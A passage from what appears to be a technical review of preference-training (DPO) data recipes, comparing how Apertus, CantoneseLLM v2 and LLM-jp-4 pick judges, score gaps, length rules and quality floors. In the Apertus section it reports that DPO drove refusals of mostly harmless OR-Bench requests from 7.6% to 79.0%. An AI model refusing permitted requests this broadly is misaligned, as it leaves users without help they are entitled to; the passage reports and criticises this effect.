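The median score of the chosen answers is 4.998, so several answers to a prompt often have nearly perfect scores, and tiny differences decide which one wins. The judge is also one of the 24 writers, and its own answer came first on 21.6% of prompts, more often than any other model's. A newer Qwen model had a slightly higher average score (4.69 against 4.65) but came first on only 16.2%. Xu and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the judge favors its own answers.

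### Offline pairs against on-policy pairs

The final 8-billion-parameter model did not train on these pairs at all. It used online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers for every batch of prompts, a judge scores them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs before the next batch. Xu and colleagues compared this with training on the ready-made, or offline, pairs. They also tried both together, starting each time from the same intermediate 8-billion-parameter model:

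| Preference training | Average, development benchmarks | Average, held-out benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 20.4 |
| Offline pairs | 54.0 | 50.8 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| On-policy pairs | 54.6 | 52.0 | 83.9 | 38.6 |
| Offline, then on-policy | 55.4 | 53.5 | 85.0 | 49.4 |
| Both in every batch | 55.5 | 53.8 | 85.0 | 41.1 |

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On-policy pairs did better on IFEval, but offline pairs did much better on AlpacaEval. The averages differ by only 0.6 and 1.2 points.

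The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because the two recipes differ in many other ways:

| | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs, final 8B recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 24, one from each model in the pool | 12, all from the model in training |
| Judge | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters |
| Score | Average of four aspects | Helpfulness only |
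| Loss | Length-normalised DPO, $\beta = 25$ | Ordinary DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Batch | 128 pairs | 256 prompts, one pair each |

The two values of $\beta$ are closer than they look, because length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. A $\beta$ of 25 therefore has the same effect as 0.1 in ordinary DPO when both answers have 250 tokens, and the same effect as 0.05 when both have 500. But the learning rate is five times as high for the on-policy pairs, and the normalisation changes how strongly long answers count. A cleaner test would score both sets of answers with the same judge and train on them with the same loss.

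The same trade-off was sharper in the 70-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, its responses averaged 253 tokens. Online DPO alone shortened them to 231, while offline DPO lengthened them to 501. The average on chat benchmarks rose from 19.5 to 39.5 with offline pairs but only to 24.2 with on-policy ones. Instruction following fell from 88.5 to 84.1 with offline pairs and stayed at 88.5 with on-policy ones. Offline training left the share of degenerate outputs at 10.6%, while online training cut it to 2.2%.

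Xu and colleagues therefore trained the larger model on offline pairs first and on-policy pairs second. They trained the smaller one using only on-policy pairs. When they repeated the comparison on later versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, mixing in offline pairs no longer helped.

### One aspect instead of four

The online stage has to score answers while training waits, so Xu and colleagues looked for a cheaper judge. Across the offline answers, the four aspect scores correlated between 0.84 and 0.92. Much of that agreement could come from strong models doing well on every aspect and hard prompts lowering every score, so the researchers subtracted these effects. For aspect $a$, prompt $p$ and model $m$, the adjusted score is

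$$\tilde{s}_{a,p,m} = s_{a,p,m} - \bar{s}_{a,p} - \bar{s}_{a,m} + \bar{s}_a$$

where $\bar{s}_{a,p}$ is the average over models for that prompt, $\bar{s}_{a,m}$ is the average over prompts for that model, and $\bar{s}_a$ is the overall average. On another dataset, with answers from 30 models to 60,829 prompts, the adjusted correlations were between 0.64 and 0.75.

They take this as evidence that one aspect can safely replace four. But online DPO compares one model's answers to the same prompt, so the adjusted correlations are the relevant ones, and they mean that any two aspects share only about 41% to 56% of their variation. The benchmark tests of the judge compare the aspects with one another, not with their average, so they can't show how much is lost by using one aspect instead of four.

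The choice of judge probably mattered more. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style, the large Qwen3 judge was right 67.9% of the time when it rated helpfulness and 80.4% when it rated truthfulness. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6 judge reached 80.9% when it rated helpfulness. Both judges ranked the correct answer first in fewer than half of the test cases in the category for precise instructions.

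### Apertus after DPO

Preference training raised the average over 37 benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.6% to 32.7% for the smaller model and from 25.9% to 59.4% for the larger one. The IFEval score rose from 85.8% to 89.6% for the smaller model but fell from 90.8% to 89.8% for the larger one.

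Part of the average gain came from reversing a loss in the reinforcement-learning stage, which had cut the smaller model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 50.8% to 27.6%. DPO raised it to 75.5%. If all the benchmarks count equally, this test accounts for about 1.3 of the 5.5 points.

DPO also had a serious side effect that the averages don't show, a large rise in refusals. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless, the smaller model refused 7.6% before DPO and 79.0% after it. The larger model's rate rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Some of these refusals are appropriate, so the increase is more informative than the exact rates. About a tenth of the training prompts come from safety datasets, where a judge may often rank a refusal first, and the models may have learned to refuse far too widely.

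### CantoneseLLM v2: pairs that repair a broken habit

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used DPO for a narrower purpose. It adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese, but the supervised fine-tuning damaged their reasoning. Across four sampled answers to each of 60,850 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of cases and the larger one in 13.2%.

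Those same answers became the raw material for preference pairs, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as a separate judge. This is how Cheng and colleagues selected the pairs:

1. The model writes two answers under a plain system prompt and two under one that asks for a very detailed response.
2. Each answer gets a composite score from the judge's ratings, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer.
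3. An answer can't be the chosen one if its reasoning isn't in Cantonese. Nor can it be if it has no reasoning and the judge rated it below 3 out of 5 overall.
4. The chosen answer is the highest-scored one that qualifies, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scored of the other three.
5. The chosen answer must also be longer than the rejected one, not counting the reasoning. If it isn't, the next-best qualifying answer takes its place.
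6. The pair stays only if the composite scores differ by at least 1.0.

These filters left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model, a fifth of the prompts, and 14,679 for the larger one, a quarter of the prompts. Cheng and colleagues first rescale the judge's ratings to run from 0 to 1, so the required gap of 1.0 isn't one point on the judge's scale. They enter the two lengths as logarithms of character counts, and these logarithms can vary by much more than 1. Depending on the weights, a difference in length could therefore make up much of the required gap.

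The two system prompts provide an unplanned test of RLCD's method, which labels answers by the prompt that produced them. Cheng and colleagues expected the system prompt that asked for detail to produce better answers. For the smaller model, however, the judge preferred the plain system prompt's answer on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on only 19.9%, with ties on the rest, so labels taken from the system prompts would have been wrong almost three times as often as right.

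The average scores on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests on Hong Kong and Cantonese, show how much DPO repaired:

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| After DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |

The smaller model regained half of what it had lost, with gains in every category. Its reasoning on eight test questions grew from 211 tokens in total to 2,652. The larger model improved by 15.9 points on the English benchmark MMLU and hardly at all elsewhere. Its problem had been repetitive reasoning that never ended, and DPO cut the share of responses that hit the length limit from 24.9% to 12.5%. A later stage of reinforcement learning raised its average to 73.2.

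### Opposite rules about length

Requiring a longer chosen answer made the models worse at following format instructions. HKCanto-Eval requires a reply with only the letter of the correct option. The share of replies that complied was 99% before supervised fine-tuning, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues blame their selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, and 29 of its 84 replies did not begin with a letter. The benchmark scores after DPO therefore understate what the models know.

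The explanation is convincing because the preferred answer is longer in every pair, so a model that always chose the longer answer would rank all 12,204 pairs correctly. The rule also targeted the wrong text. The defect was missing reasoning, but the rule lengthened the final answer, which was already complete.

Meta-Rewarding applies the opposite rule, favouring short chosen answers and long rejected ones. This also gives the model a length cue, but it counteracts the judge's bias toward long answers.

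A cap on the ratio of the two answers' lengths favours neither the longer nor the shorter one. With a cap of 1.5, a 300-word answer could pair only with answers of 200 to 450 words, whichever of the two was better. The longer answer might still win more often in the remaining pairs, so a developer would need to check for that too.

### LLM-jp-4: which models may judge

Apertus uses two Qwen models as judges, and CantoneseLLM uses Gemini. A model's terms of use may restrict what other developers can do with its output, a legal question that comes before the choice of any threshold. LLM-jp-4 is a pair of Japanese models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose training also ends with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, build training data only with models whose open-source licences are compatible with their own release terms.

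The rule excludes OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, and Llama, whose licence sets naming requirements for models trained on its output. Liu and colleagues also don't use any public dataset that an excluded model helped to build, even if the dataset itself has a permissive licence. The rule would therefore exclude UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings and any scores from Gemini.

The alternative is to label the data again, as Liu and colleagues did with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. A Llama model had labelled the 450,000 pages used to train that classifier, so they had Qwen3-32B label the same pages with the same prompt. They then trained a new classifier and ran it over all 24.5 billion documents in the original collection. A developer could replace the judge of a preference dataset in the same way, but would have to set the score-gap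 threshold again.

### The gap or the chosen answer

The Apertus and CantoneseLLM teams both look for a large difference between the two answers. Xu and colleagues cite the Delta Learning Hypothesis (Geng and colleagues, 2025), which holds that the gain comes from the gap between the two answers, not from the absolute quality of either. They also cite *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze and colleagues, 2026), which compared max-min selection with several other ways of pairing answers and found that max-min worked best. Their rating prompts come from the same paper, and Melikidze is also a member of the Apertus core team.

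Olmo 3 applies the same principle by pairing answers from a large and a small Qwen3 model. Both models are also in the Apertus pool, where the judge gave their answers average scores of 4.43 and 2.62 respectively. Pairing them on the Apertus prompts would therefore produce an average gap of about 1.8, less than half the gap from max-min selection across all 24 models.

The success of max-min selection doesn't settle what causes the gain. Taking the highest-scored answer widens the gap, but it also gives the model the best available example to learn from. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two. They collected answers from several sources for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and sorted five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst. They then trained Tülu 3 8B, which had a length-controlled win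 rate of 12.7% at the start, on different combinations. Each win rate is an average over three runs:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average score of chosen answer | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% |
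| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% |

In the first row and the last three, the quality of the chosen answer is confounded with the size of the gap, since both increase together. Other rows separate the two better. "Best over low" has nearly the same gap as "low over worst" but a win rate almost 9 points higher. "Best over high" also has a higher win rate than "high over worst", with less than half the gap.

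On these prompts, the win rate rose steadily as the rejected answer got worse, and so did the scores on MMLU and IFEval. The win rate differed by only 2.9 points between the narrowest gap and the widest. There was no such trend on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected answer has no consistent effect.

A second experiment controls the gap more carefully:

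| Average score of chosen answer | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

When the chosen answers were identical, a wider score gap raised the win rate by 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. When the gap was almost constant, better chosen and rejected answers raised it by 8.7 and 7.1 points. For each point of reward, the win rate rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points when both answers improved, and by less than 1 point when only the gap widened.

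This contradicts the strict form of the Delta Learning Hypothesis, in which absolute quality shouldn't matter. The results are still consistent with a weaker form, because even the pairs in the last row, in which both answers were poor, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%. Pan and colleagues don't report how Skywork scored the starting model's answers, so we can't tell whether the model learned from answers worse than its own, which is the case where delta learning would be most useful.

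These results don't count against a score-gap threshold either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even the smallest average gap in the table, 1.34, means labellers would agree with the label about 79% of the time. COIG-P's threshold removes pairs whose order is close to a guess, and Pan and colleagues didn't build a dataset of such pairs. It seems that the gap matters until the labels are reliable, and that the chosen answer's quality matters more after that.

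### What the theory supports

Pan and colleagues also derive where DPO would end up if training ran to its exact solution. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two sides of a pair are independent draws, the final model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

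They point out that with $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$. The model then simply reproduces the chosen answers, which suggests that their quality sets a ceiling. At the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, the picture changes. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time, an average one 50% and a bad one 30%, while the chosen answers are 40% good, 50% average and 10% bad:

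| $\beta$ | Good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model gives the good answer almost every time, although fewer than half of the chosen answers are good. Its answers are far better on average than its training examples because the result depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected sides. The formula therefore fits delta learning at least as well as it fits the idea of a ceiling. However, real training stops long before this point, and the formula can only raise the probability of answers that appear in the data.

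Another of their theorems concerns pairs with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers that the current model writes during training. The argument has three steps:

1. While the implicit reward gap is small, every pair has a gradient weight of about one half.
2. The pushes away from the rejected answers then cancel out on average. A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over its own answers is zero.
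3. What remains is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a small term that keeps the model near the reference.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, fine-tuning on only the best answers gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for this kind of online DPO. On Open Assistant, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%, respectively.

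Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, as their model did not improve when trained to imitate its own top-rated answers. The results probably differ because Pan and colleagues took their chosen answers from several other models, so imitation could teach something new. When all the answers are on-policy, as in self-rewarding or the online stage of Apertus, the model can already write the chosen answer, so more of the improvement has to come from the contrast with the rejected one. The chosen answer may therefore matter more than the rejected one mainly when several models write the answers.

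Adding a few on-policy answers to such a pool helped most when the existing chosen answers were good. Pan and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each of a tenth of the prompts. If the best of the eight scored higher than the chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected answer. With the best chosen answers, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With medium ones, it rose from a reported 25.8% to 27.7%, but the 25.8% and the four other scores beside it match the run with low-tier chosen answers. The run with medium ones had scored 26.7%, which would make the gain one point. Replacing a fifth of the pairs instead of a tenth brought no further improvement in either case.

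### Quality floors

If the chosen answer's quality matters so much, a minimum score for it may be as useful as a minimum gap between the two scores. The two rules can select different pairs. Suppose a judge scores one pair 3 against 1 and another 5 against 4. A minimum gap of 2 keeps only the first pair, while a minimum score of 4 for the chosen answer keeps only the second. The experiments with tiers suggest that the second pair is better, provided the judge ranked its answers correctly.

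Apertus hardly needs either rule. Only 3.2% of its chosen answers score below 4, because at least one of the 24 models nearly always answers well. A minimum score for the chosen answer matters more when one model writes all the answers, since the best of four can still be poor. In CantoneseLLM, a chosen answer without reasoning must score at least 3, but one with Cantonese reasoning can have any rating.

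A fixed floor also becomes too lenient as the model improves, because an answer that was a good example at the start may be worse than what the model writes after a thousand steps. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a moving floor instead. During training, a reward model compares the answers in the dataset with new ones from the current model, and the method drops pairs whose answers score lower than the new ones. This keeps the model from imitating answers worse than its own, but it also removes the weak pairs that, according to delta learning, can still improve a model.
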